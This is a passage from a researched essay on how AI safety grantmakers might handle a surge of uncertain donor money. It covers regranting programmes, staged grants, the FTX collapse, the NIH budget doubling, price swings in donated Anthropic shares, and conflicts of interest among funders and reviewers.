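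Funders can also be fast without regranting. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the training organisation BlueDot Impact takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000. Its application takes about 15 minutes. Small sums and short forms may explain as much of the speed as not having a committee.

### Quick advances and slower rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, combines a slow process with a fast one. Twelve part-time recommenders judged its main 2026 round. They don't vote, so an applicant needs a few strong supporters rather than a majority. Applications closed on 22 April, and SFF announced the results on 30 September. The round now totals 115 grants worth $63 million, compared with the $14–28 million SFF had expected to recommend.

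Applicants who can't wait five months can seek an advance, which SFF calls a speculation grant. About 40 "Speculators" each have roughly $400,000–500,000 to give away, or $20 million in total. One of the first, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, received $200,000 and used his blog post *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) to invite readers to apply. According to the listing *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, one application covers both the advance and the main round, and a decision on the advance can come within a week. An advance also guarantees a place in the next main round. Over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one, so getting the longer review depends largely on a single Speculator's quick approval.

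Lightcone Commons, a similar process that started in 2026, lets invited "direct grantors" pay a project immediately. It then reimburses them from the first money the next round awards to that project.

The team behind the grantmaking.ai database tried a public round with three reviewers and $1 million. In *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, it offered $5,000–50,000 per project and guaranteed priority review to anyone who applied by 13 July. It aimed to finish all decisions by 28 July. The team received 581 applications, reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 projects received an average of $30,303. The round closed in July, so applicants who met the priority deadline should have waited little more than two weeks.

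At the same average grant size, the 58 projects that were endorsed but not funded would have needed about $1.8 million. One commenter on the announcement thought there was more money available than great applicants. The endorsements suggest otherwise for small grants, although endorsing a project is easier than paying for it. Recipients promised quarterly public updates, but it is too early to judge their work. The team has not announced a second round.

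| Programme | People deciding | Money per person | Grants | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, 2022 | Over 100 | $100,000 to a few million | 168 for $31 million by mid-June | Usually within 72 hours of a recommendation |
| Manifund, 2025 | 13 | $100,000 or more | 146 for $2.0 million | Can be under a week from recommendation to payment |
| SFF advances, 2026 | About 40 | $400,000–500,000 | Total budget of about $20 million | As little as a week from application |
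| SFF main round, 2026 | 12 | Shared pool | 115 for $63 million | Five months from the deadline |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 3 | Shared pool of $1 million | 33 for $1 million | About two weeks from the priority deadline |

These times are measured from different starting points. The Future Fund's 72 hours don't include the time the regrantor spent finding the project and talking to its founders.

### Where the money goes

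The Future Fund had more than 100 regrantors, but more than half had made no grants by mid-June. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the $31 million granted, while 110 grants of under $50,000 totalled about $2 million. So at most 11 regrantors chose where about three quarters of the money went.

Manifund's grants were smaller but also clustered. Forethought, which studies how society might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors, or 18% of the 2025 total. The eight best-funded projects got 55%, and seven of those had more than one backer. Manifund shows how much each project has raised, so the regrantors weren't paying twice for the same work. But when several of them back one project, the programme reaches fewer projects.

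Some of this money went to organisations that larger funders already knew. Four regrantors gave a total of $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, gave about half of his remaining budget and wrote that this wasn't the kind of project he had meant to support. Two others wrote that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual funders, so they may have been filling a gap. Still, Lightcone isn't the kind of little-known recipient that Manifund most wants its regrantors to find.

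Manifund argues that a few successes can prove a programme's value. Its main example is Timaeus, which started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four regrantors. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund calculates that if its grant had been an investment, the stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget of all its regranting so far.

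I don't find that calculation convincing, because it values research by what another funder agreed to pay for it and assumes that nobody else would have funded Timaeus at the start. Manifund's list of hits also leaves out grants such as the $20,000 that regrantor Ryan Kidd gave to Luthien and the $10,000 he gave to Coordinal Research. Both projects had stopped by summer 2026. Such failures are normal when a programme backs very new projects, and they cost little. Judging the programme would require assessing a fair sample of all 331 of its grants.

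Manifund is asking donors for $2–5 million for 2026. With $5 million, it might start 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each, leaving about $1 million. It also wants AI company employees to fund part of their own regranting budgets while it handles the payments. Manifund's *Find funding fast* reports that Leo Gao tested this arrangement with ten grants of $10,000.

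### When one person overrules the reviewers

The best evidence on individual discretion comes from ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds high-risk energy research. Outside experts score each full proposal, but a programme director decides which to recommend, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) covers 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which directors selected 31%.

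Of 165 finished projects, 55% had average scores too low to win funding on a simple ranking. If directors had ignored the scores, about 69% would have. Directors seemed to want at least one reviewer to strongly support a proposal. Each extra point in a proposal's highest score, on a five-point scale, raised its chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while its lowest score made almost no difference. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even over others with the same average score.

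The low-ranked projects did about as well as the high-ranked ones on papers, patents and commercial progress, but the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable gap. Low-ranked projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a paper, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. It is also impossible to know how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have turned out.

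Programme directors also had much more to base their decisions on than most regrantors do. They were technical experts on the agency's staff, and for a typical proposal they had three outside reviews and the applicant's reply. They also have a legal duty to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Goldstein and Kearney's results support letting a well-informed person overrule an average score, but they are much weaker support for letting someone do so who works alone for a few hours a month and sees no reviews.

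### Whether many judges make different mistakes

People with different jobs, cities and specialities meet different researchers, so a group of regrantors can search more widely than one office. They should also make different mistakes, so if one of them is too easily impressed by famous universities, that bias affects only that person's share of the money.

This second benefit depends on how alike the regrantors are. Suppose each one's taste makes their grants better or worse than expected, and these errors have a correlation of r between any two regrantors (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical). Twelve regrantors with equal budgets then spread the risk as well as this number of independent ones:

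12 ÷ (1 + 11r).

If r is 0.2, twelve regrantors are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones, and if it is 0.5, to fewer than two.

Nobody has measured r in AI safety, but overlap among the people and donors involved suggests it is well above zero. All three of grantmaking.ai's reviewers were already Manifund regrantors, and one of them, Marcus Abramovitch, also leads Manifund's $500,000 Falcon Fund. Several of Manifund's 2025 regrantors had earlier received money through the programme. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient's money, is also providing $29 million for SFF's 2026 main round.

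Regrantors also influence one another directly. Evan Hubinger was the first to fund Timaeus, and two others added money because of his grant and endorsement, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*. That choice seems to have turned out well, but a mistake could spread the same way. A commenter on grantmaking.ai's announcement suggested collecting reviewers' first opinions privately, before they read anyone else's. The grantmaking.ai team had considered preventing reviewers from seeing each other's scores but decided not to for the first round.

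Some overlap is unavoidable in a small field, and a complete outsider might make more mistakes. A funder can still avoid choosing several people from the same organisation or group of friends. Manifund tries to cover different places, subjects and employers, and mostly avoids inviting people who already make grants.

### Checks on regrantors

Regrantors' local knowledge often comes from knowing the applicant, so they will sometimes fund friends. ARPA-E handles conflicts of interest by giving the proposal to another programme director, who also manages the project if it wins. Manifund's regrantors tend to disclose conflicts instead. Lauren Mangla, for example, gave $50,000 to Lightcone and wrote that her employer was working with it. Disclosure helps readers judge a grant but leaves the decision with the person who has the conflict. A funder could let regrantors suggest grants to friends and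 colleagues but require somebody else to approve those grants.

Regranting programs need a way to veto potentially harmful projects, because any one regrantor can approve a grant. Suppose all twelve regrantors consider the same harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, as funders did in the earlier example. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 72%. If a staff member then vetoes three out of four such projects, the chance falls to 18%.

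The funder should decide beforehand who can block a grant and on what grounds. In 2026 SFF asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30–35 disputed grants. These organisations had no power to decide, but some of SFF's messages wrongly implied that they did. SFF's administrators later admitted that the year's process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some recommenders. Some applicants whom recommenders wanted to fund received nothing. SFF also withdrew one researcher's grant because of his public statements, after paying him an advance.

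Full-time grantmakers may know things that a temporary judge doesn't. Muehlhauser said he had specific information that made him doubt some of SFF's grantees, and wondered whether recommenders with more time and context would have made the same choices. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient share what it knows with SFF. A regrantor can ask an established funder for warnings in one email, and this needn't delay a grant by more than a day or two.

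When regrantors publish their reasons for a grant, they help other donors and create a record that people can check later. Manifund thinks early public comments by two regrantors helped Timaeus raise money from SFF. Regrantors may leave their doubts out of public comments, so the funder should also ask about any doubts privately.

Scoring grants afterwards is difficult. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, SFF raises or lowers each Speculator's budget based on how its main process later values their grants. This rewards Speculators for predicting what the recommenders will like, even if both groups share blind spots. In Manifold's *Austin's Scores*, Austin Chen reviewed an earlier round of small grants and found that three projects accounted for almost all the value. He had at first thought one of them looked like a scam, and he doubted that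 the people choosing projects, himself included, had been very good at picking winners.

A funder also can't tell from a few grants who has good judgement. If each grant has a one in ten chance of being a major success, a regrantor who makes ten grants has a 35% chance of having no major successes. A regrantor with twice that success rate still has an 11% chance of having none. A funder should therefore base the first renewal on whether the regrantor searched hard for projects, explained their choices and declared conflicts of interest, and wait several years before relying on results.

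### Twelve regrantors for the example funder

With half the proposals getting light review, the example funder's plan needed 3,360 hours for 160 proposals, an average of 21 hours each. Its three grantmakers have 2,970 hours. Suppose the funder gives $500,000 to each of twelve regrantors, or $6 million in total. It then has $54 million left to place itself, which means about 16 fewer proposals and 336 fewer hours of work. The remaining work takes 3,024 hours, only 54 more than the grantmakers have.

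Supervising regrantors uses some of the time saved. If choosing and briefing each one takes ten hours, that adds 120 hours, bringing the total to 3,144. Regranting is still a good use of those 120 hours, because the funder could prepare only about $2 million of projects itself in the same time.

Once the money arrives, the funder also has to check each grant for conflicts, harm and legal problems. If the regrantors' grants average $50,000, there will be 120 of them, and checking them at an hour and a half each will take 180 hours. At Manifund's average of $14,000, there would be about 430 grants and over 640 hours of checks. The funder should therefore set a minimum grant size or pay someone else to handle the payments. Manifund asks donors for 5%, which would be $300,000.

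Regrantors also have limited time. Manifund hopes each will give at least five hours a month. At five hours a month, a regrantor making ten grants over six months has three hours for each, compared with 12 in the funder's light review. Three hours may be enough for someone who has followed an applicant's work for years, but not for someone who doesn't know the applicant.

A budget of $500,000 is also a lot for a new regrantor. Manifund's regrantors gave away about $150,000 each in the 2025 cycle. The example funder could start all twelve with $200,000 each, keep the other $3.6 million for those who use their budgets well, and take back anything unspent after six months.

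One advantage of regrantors when funding is uncertain is that they don't have to pick projects until the money arrives. A project approved nine months earlier may be out of date by then, but a regrantor chosen at the same time for good judgement and useful contacts will probably still have them. The funder should ask regrantors not to promise anyone a grant before the money arrives.

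## Releasing money in stages when its arrival is uncertain

The example funder plans to give $6 million to regrantors and make 36 grants of $1.5 million each with the other $54 million. That plan assumes that all $60 million arrives on one day. But gifts of Anthropic shares will come in stages and at unpredictable prices, so the funder might get only half the money, or get it late. It can limit the damage by paying each grant in tranches.

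### How a staged grant works

A staged grant needs a first payment large enough to fund work that answers a question, a date when the funder decides whether to continue, conditions for the next payment, and money set aside for it.

For example, suppose a new organisation of five people costs $1 million a year, so a first tranche of $500,000 pays for six months. If the funder waits until the end of the sixth month to decide on further funding, the staff will spend the last weeks looking for other jobs. If it decides at the end of the fourth month, the team can continue without a break if approved, and still has two months' money if turned down. The funder keeps the remaining $1 million in reserve, because otherwise the team could meet every condition and still have to start fundraising.

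A reserve may also make the funder more willing to start risky projects. Lerchenmueller's *Does more money lead to more innovation?* (2018) cites a theory that financiers avoid such projects when they doubt they can pay for the later stages. But it adds that staged funding often doesn't suit highly original work, which can need long periods of trial and error before anyone can judge it. A theorist with a two-year problem may have nothing useful to report in month four, so it would be better to fund her for the full two years or not at all.

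Each decision also takes staff time. At eight hours each, 36 decisions would take 288 hours, most of a month's work for the three grantmakers.

### What the next payment should depend on

An output condition counts something the team produces, such as two papers or three new hires. A learning condition depends on whether the team has answered a question that affects what it should do next.

The written-reasoning project has a natural learning condition, because its brief already requires the project to end if the first experiment finds less than a 10-point difference between the penalised copies and the others. The funder could require the team to complete that experiment and share the data, whatever the result. It would then pay for the rest of the project only if the experiment found an effect to repair.

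Researchers can meet an output target without learning anything, by splitting one result into two papers or hiring people before there is work for them. A learning condition is harder to game, but a team whose salaries depend on a 10-point difference has a reason to keep changing the tasks until it finds one. The funder can agree on the analysis with the team beforehand and have an outside researcher rerun it. It can also promise to consider the team's next idea first if the result is negative, so that the team loses less by reporting it honestly.

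For some grants, the funder wants output. A fellowship that has promised to train 20 people should have to show that it recruited them.

### Evidence from US energy grants

The US Department of Energy has long funded small firms in two phases. In 2013 a firm could win up to $150,000 to spend about nine months testing an idea, and then apply for up to $1 million for a larger demonstration. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, so the economist Sabrina Howell could compare firms just above the cutoff with similar firms just below it.

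Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, found that the small first award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and of earning revenue from 52% to 63%. The officials' rankings did not predict which firms would do well, so investors had little reason to treat an award as a sign of quality. Howell concludes that the money helped mainly by paying for tests. Oscilla Power, which was developing a way to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a first award in May 2011 to test its design. It raised $1.6 million from investors that November, and its chief executive credited the tests.

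The second phase did much less per dollar. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, counted patents and gave more weight to those that later patents cited. In her main model, the first award multiplied a firm's total by about 2.5, while the second, which cost nearly seven times as much, doubled it. In another model, both effects were roughly 30%. First awards also led to more staff and higher revenue, but she found no clear effect of second awards on either.

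The comparison is biased against the second phase, because 37% of first-phase winners never applied for it. Some had failed, but others no longer needed the money. Within two years, 19% of the non-applicants had raised venture capital, compared with 8% of the applicants. Howell also warns against simply moving the money into first awards, because the chance of a second award attracts applicants.

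Howell compared firms that won grants with firms that didn't. No group received the whole $1.15 million at the start, so her results support small early grants but don't show whether staging works better than paying everything upfront. Successful energy firms could also raise money from investors, whereas an alignment team's next payment will probably have to come from a philanthropist.

Alignment funders shouldn't copy the programme's long delay between awards, because an alignment team with other job offers would not wait that long. The first half of the second award reached firms about two years after the first award, more than a year after the nine-month project was due to end.

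### When FTX's promises failed

Releasing money in stages protects a funder against a weak project, but the team may lose later payments if the funder fails. The Future Fund, which FTX financed, began in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff resigned the same day and said they were unlikely to be able to honour their commitments.

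Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate at Cambridge that October, after the Future Fund promised him $158,000 for fees and living costs. The money hadn't arrived when FTX collapsed. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source, and he left on 1 February. Others had changed careers, including a law student who took a grant from the fund instead of a possible job at a law firm. There is no reliable count of people who gave up jobs for grants they never received.

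People who had already received their money might have to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order recipients to return payments made in the 90 days before a filing, and in February 2023 FTX's new managers asked for money back. One recipient of more than $150,000 told Howcroft that they were trying to return it.

FTX had made over 1,200 charitable donations. Its lawyers pursued the largest first and decided the smallest weren't worth the legal costs. According to Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*, a note from Open Philanthropy's legal team, they recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. The charity Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that its British and American arms had paid back $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The American deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, but *The FTX bankruptcy statute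 of limitations has expired* warns that large recipients in other countries might still face some risk.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, was the obvious funder to rescue stranded FTX grantees, and it set up a programme for them. But its assets had fallen by about half during 2022, and it had paused new commitments to its work on catastrophic risks, which includes AI safety. It lifted the pause early in 2023. Berger (2024) writes in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that his organisation had expected FTX to eventually give tens of billions of dollars in these areas. FTX's collapse cut its estimate of the areas' future funding by more than half.

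Kettnaker lost his place because the funder still held the money, as is always the case with a second tranche. The example funder could reduce this risk by moving the reserve to an independent charity as soon as it makes the grant. That wouldn't have stopped FTX's creditors, who recovered money from independent charities too. But prosecutors accused FTX's founder of stealing customers' money, and Anthropic's donors face no similar accusation. A fall in the share price is a much more likely problem for them.

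### When the NIH's budget stopped growing

A surge can harm a field even when funders keep their promises. Congress doubled the NIH's budget from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* describes the increase as a surprise to scientists. Universities then grew as though the budget would keep rising. Medical schools had 48% more staff with PhDs in 2004 than in 1993, according to *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows*. The number of postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after their doctorates) also rose quickly, but *Are Graduate Students Rational?* reports no matching rise in permanent posts.

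Then the growth stopped, and between 2003 and 2015 the NIH's budget lost 22% of its purchasing power. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* compares the five years ending in 2003 with the five years ending in 2015. The number of applicants rose from about 60,000 to almost 90,000, while the number who won a grant stayed at about 27,500, so the share of applicants who won one fell from 46% to about 31%. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* blames much of this on a long-standing belief that funding would keep expanding.

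The way a funder pays for long grants can make the drop sharper. Suppose a funder makes four-year grants that each cost $1 million a year, and pays them from each year's budget. With a steady budget of $100 million a year, it can make 25 new grants a year. If its budget doubles over five years, it makes 66 new grants in the fifth year. If the budget then stays at $200 million, it can make only 42 the next year, because the rest of the money goes to grants it has already made. A funder that set aside the full cost of each grant at the start would make 50 in both years.

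Unlike the NIH, a philanthropic funder can carry unspent money into the next year, so it can avoid that drop. But it still has to consider how the people it brings into the field will be funded after their grants end. If the example funder's 36 grants all go to new five-person organisations, the grants will pay for 180 people for 18 months. Keeping them employed after that will cost $36 million a year.

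The extra money may also have made scientists more cautious. Lerchenmueller compared scientists who won their first major NIH grant before the doubling with others who won theirs near its end. He matched both groups with similar scientists who had no such grant. Winning a grant when money was more plentiful was associated with 14% fewer papers in the five years after the grant, 16% fewer citations and 9% less novelty. The strongest scientists accounted for most of the decline, and he thinks they chose safer projects because money was easier to get. But the later group spent most of those five years under a flat budget, so they may have chosen safer projects because they feared they wouldn't get another grant.

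### Donors who own the same shares

Alignment research faces a risk that medical research did not, because much of its new money will come from shares in the companies it studies. TNW argues that if those shares fall, the budget for checking AI companies shrinks just as the need for checks grows. The teams would lose their funding whatever caused the fall, but the need for their work would depend on the cause. A serious accident would make the work more urgent, while a crash because AI had disappointed customers might make it less so.

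Having several donors gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the example funder expected $12 million from each of five donors, each with a 70% chance of paying. If their decisions were independent, the chance of receiving nothing would be 0.2%. If all five depended entirely on the same share price, it would be 30%, the same as with one donor.

In September 2026, Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much money would come, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. The sums also change with Anthropic's share price. A pledge of 617,500 shares would have been worth $60 million at the close of the first day of trading, less than $51.3 million within a week, and about $74 million by 4 December.

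Coefficient went through a fall of this kind in 2022, and much of the loss came from its main donor's shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company. Berger, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, reports that its grants still rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* plotted the organisation's spending against estimates of its main donor's wealth and found little correlation.

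A large fund can keep giving through a bad year, but its giving may grow less than planned. Coefficient tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2022 to charities that GiveWell recommends, but gave $350 million. It later reduced that to $100 million a year, partly because GiveWell had attracted other donors. Most of the money alignment funders now expect is also planned growth. New donors have no record of steady giving, and some of their wealth is in a single company.

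### Reserves, promises and the cost of stopping

The simplest protection is to sell donated shares early and keep the proceeds in cash. If the example funder sells only enough to pay for regranting and first tranches, it has $36 million left in shares. If their price halves before the decision date, the funder can continue at most 18 of its 36 projects, however well they have done.

The forum post *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist* makes a broader case for selling. One reason is that when Anthropic does well, the whole field has more money, so an extra dollar does less good. The post gives about five times as much weight to another reason, that other investments might earn more. Its examples are mostly AI shares bought with borrowed money or through options. Those may suit a donor who wants to give over many years, but they are a poor choice for money needed to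 pay salaries in six months.

Selling has drawbacks too. The post concedes that investors might lose confidence if Anthropic's co-founders sold most of their shares. It also roughly estimates, with Claude's help, that selling a tenth of the company over six months would lower the price by 8%. A sale of 617,500 shares is far too small to have either effect. The funder might still regret selling, since the price rose about 37% between the close on 23 November and 4 December. It could sell enough to cover everything it has promised and let the donor decide about the rest.

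The funder should also tell teams how far they can rely on each promise.

| Promise | What stands behind it | What the team can safely do |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Cash the funder already has and has reserved for this grant | Hire, sign leases and turn down other offers |
| Conditional on results | Reserved cash, which the funder will release if the first stage succeeds | Plan the next stage, but keep contracts short |
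| Conditional on new money | A donor's pledge, or shares the donor can't yet sell | Prepare if somebody pays for the time, and accept other money |

Even a sincere pledge can fall through. Money already in a donor-advised fund is safer, but it can lose value if the account holds Anthropic shares, and the donor can still recommend a different charity.

Wind-down money covers the costs of stopping properly, including notice pay, finishing a nearly complete experiment, and writing up what the team learned. If the team has trained models that hide their shortcuts, it also pays someone to delete them or store them safely. For the five-person organisation, two months cost about $167,000, a third of the first tranche. The team should receive this money at the start, so that it still has it if the funder fails. It shouldn't count on a rescue. Foundations that gave bridging money after the US government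 cut science funding in 2025 warned that they could "fill gaps, not gulfs", as Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026) reports.

A funder can also make some purchases partly reversible. When FTX's promises made money look plentiful, Open Philanthropy helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford. It agreed with the grantee in advance that it would ask for a sale if the venue wasn't worth its cost, and it later asked for one. Berger doesn't think a grant is a mistake just because it falls below a later, higher bar. He thinks that if a funder's expected money halves and none of its past grants fall below the new bar, it was too cautious before. He regrets this grant because critics treated the abbey as a symbol of self-indulgence, and a sale couldn't undo that.

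### Thirty-six starts or sixteen full grants

If all $60 million arrives, the example funder can pay 36 first tranches of $500,000 each ($18 million in total) and reserve $36 million for second payments of $1 million each. If half the projects stop at the decision date, $18 million of the reserve becomes available for new projects.

Now suppose the funder starts all 36 projects but only $30 million arrives. Regranting takes $6 million and the first tranches take $18 million. That leaves $6 million, enough to continue six projects. The other 30 have to stop, including any that did well. The funder could instead have used the $24 million left after regranting to pay for 16 projects in full.

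Whether it is better to fund 16 projects in full or to start 36 and continue six depends on how unequal the projects are and how much the first stage reveals. Suppose one project in six is excellent and worth ten units if completed, and the rest are worth one each. Sixteen full grants, chosen without knowing which projects are excellent, are then worth 40 units on average. The 36 starts include six excellent projects. If the funder continues those six, it gets 60 units, and if it picks six at random, it gets 15 on average. To do better than the 16 full grants, it has to continue at least four of the excellent projects. If excellent projects are worth only three times as much as the others, the 36 starts can't match the 16 full grants even if the funder continues all six excellent ones.

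This leaves out the value of the 30 first experiments, which might be considerable, and the harm of sending up to 150 people to look for work at the same time.

The funder can avoid the worst of this by starting only as many projects as the money it already has can support. With $24 million for direct grants and half the projects likely to continue, it could start 24 projects and fund 12 to completion. On average, four of the 24 would be excellent, and if the funder kept three of those, it would do about as well as if it had made 16 full grants. It is also easier to identify the weaker half of the projects than the best sixth.

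But more than half might deserve to continue. If the funder starts 20 projects, it has enough to continue 14 of them, which is a safer margin. It can start the other 16 when the rest of the money arrives. Projects that have little value unless they are finished, such as a fellowship with a fixed intake, should get full funding from the first $24 million.

### Measuring whether the pipeline works

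The amount of money approved is easy to count but doesn't show whether the preparation worked. The example funder could instead track these measures, all of which need records from before the money arrives.

| Measure | How to count it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Days to payment | From full proposal to money in the team's account, or from the money's arrival for a project already in the pool. Report the median and the slowest tenth | A good median that hides months of delay for new organisations |
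| Approvals still valid | Share of approved projects that pass the recheck when the money comes | Well below the 75% the plan assumes |
| Projects stopped | Share that end at the decision date, with the reason | None at all, or many that stop only because money ran out |
| Results against forecasts | The chance of success written down at approval, compared with what happened | Projects rated 80% do no better than those rated 40% |

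Why projects stop matters as much as how many stop. Among the energy firms Howell studied, many that didn't seek a second award had found better funding elsewhere. An alignment project might stop because it has answered its question, because its method failed, or because a company has hired the whole team. If every project continues, either the funder chose unusually well or its grantmakers find it hard to turn down people they know.

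Forecasts should be about something an outsider can check. For the written-reasoning project, a grantmaker might record a 60% chance that the first experiment reaches its 10-point threshold. If the funder gives all 36 projects a 60% chance of meeting their own conditions, it should expect about 22 successes. Any number from 16 to 27 would be consistent with accurate forecasts, so a single round can reveal only large forecasting errors.

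The funder could also test whether staging is worth the trouble. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects of doubling the NIH's budget mixed and argues that any future increase should come with money for experiments and evaluation. Where the funder can't decide between tranches and a single payment, it could assign projects to one or the other by lot, set aside the same total for both groups, and have independent researchers compare the results two years later.

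## Donors' interests and the projects a pool leaves out

The example funder's records of payments, stopped projects and forecasts cover only the projects it approved. They leave out work that nobody proposed because applicants expected the donor to dislike it, and work that reviewers kept setting aside because it was hard to describe. Projects can be lost in either way without anyone intending it. Many of the new donors work at AI companies, and some of the organisations hoping for their gifts exist to judge those companies.

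### What Anthropic's donors may prefer

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller expects Anthropic wealth to go overwhelmingly to technical research and to crowd out efforts to stop AI development. He thinks people who became rich at Anthropic tend to believe that enough talent and money will solve alignment within a few years, and that building more capable models helps. He expects funders who distribute their gifts to feel pressure to agree, and researchers who live on the grants to avoid criticising the industry. He argues that if alignment can't be solved in time, such research does harm, because it reassures legislators and the public while the companies continue their work. A campaigner for PauseAI, which wants a halt to development, goes further in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, predicting that meaningful technical safety work will come only after a pause.

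Sophie Kim, who is setting up a service to advise donors on neglected areas of AI safety, also expects the money to go mostly to technical work. But she thinks alignment research is worth funding even if nobody knows whether the problem is solvable.

There is a good case for letting these donors fund what they know. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a frequent critic of charitable giving in these circles, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry, where they are the experts. Someone who has helped prepare a model for release probably knows which safety checks take too long and can recognise a proposal that would help.

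Anthropic and its staff have also funded some efforts to limit the industry. By March 2026 the company had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians. But supporting regulation is very different from wanting development to stop, and according to Transformer, groups such as PauseAI were unlikely to receive much money.

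Disagreement between donors and parts of the field has since grown. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some prominent safety researchers openly broke with Anthropic before its listing. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the "most likely company to get everyone killed". He was describing his own contacts, so his remark doesn't show how common the view is. Anthropic replies that it is showing rivals that a careful company can succeed, so that they compete on safety too.

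A donor who can't tell who is right could support both approaches. Suppose only one of them will turn out to matter, and doubling an approach's budget halves the good done by an extra dollar. Each approach should then get a share of the field's money equal to its chance of being the one that matters. Someone who gives Miller a one-in-five chance of being right should want a fifth of all spending to go to slowing or stopping development. If the field currently spends much less than that, the donor should give only to such work until its share reaches a fifth. The calculation leaves out Miller's claim that technical research can do harm, and including it would raise the share.

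### One dominant funder

Rough figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which count some grants twice, imply that Coefficient gave about 70% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025 and will give a little over half in 2026. Its share is expected to fall partly because the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, may give $250 million in 2026. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the team responsible for that money, so a new funder isn't necessarily more independent of the industry.

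Coefficient Giving itself argues for more funders in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), where it admits that it was slow to expand technical grants and says other donors could correct its blind spots. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient's money, declines to fund some work that Coefficient likes, including that of some conservative policy groups. And if a grantee limits Coefficient to half its budget to avoid depending on it, each dollar from another donor lets the grantee accept one more from Coefficient. For such reasons, Coefficient estimates that it can usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants.

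Coefficient made that estimate itself while it was recruiting donors to advise. It already advised more than 20 donors on AI safety, who bring more money but perhaps not a different view of what to fund. Some grantees also still rely on one funder for most of their grant money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50 million in grants of known size since 2022, 96% of it from Coefficient. Epoch also earns money from contracts, so Coefficient's share of its total income is lower.

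Coefficient Giving has close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in the company, and Pollard reports that in 2025 they moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient bars its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, but the rule doesn't cover friendships or shared beliefs.

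Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone can't establish that, since a grantmaker with no ties to Anthropic might also think a pause campaign would fail. It would be more informative to see whether donors without AI shares also decline to fund the group, though some of them might be following Coefficient's advice.

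Shared opinions can narrow a pool even when no one has a financial conflict of interest. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes funders and researchers who share offices, friends and partners in a few cities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for one approach to understanding models' internal workings "misguided" and blames Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers close to them for it. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to that approach keep rediscovering existing methods. Transformer is an interested party because Coefficient is its main funder, although the article criticizes the circle Coefficient belongs to. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* promises independence from its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

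### Gifts to organisations that check AI companies

Anthropic's safety policy recommends independent reviews by bodies with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on the February 2026 version, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do those reviews. Wenar sees inherent risks in paying people to hold you accountable, and thinks competitive pressure will be hard to resist without industry-wide accountability. His worry makes sense even if every reviewer is honest, because a company that dislikes a review can choose a more lenient reviewer next time, and its staff can give elsewhere. A rule that bound every company to the same reviewers would stop it from switching, though its staff could still move their donations.

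Organisations have set very different rules on such money.

| Organisation | Work | Money from AI companies and their staff | Rule as of |
|---|---|---|---|
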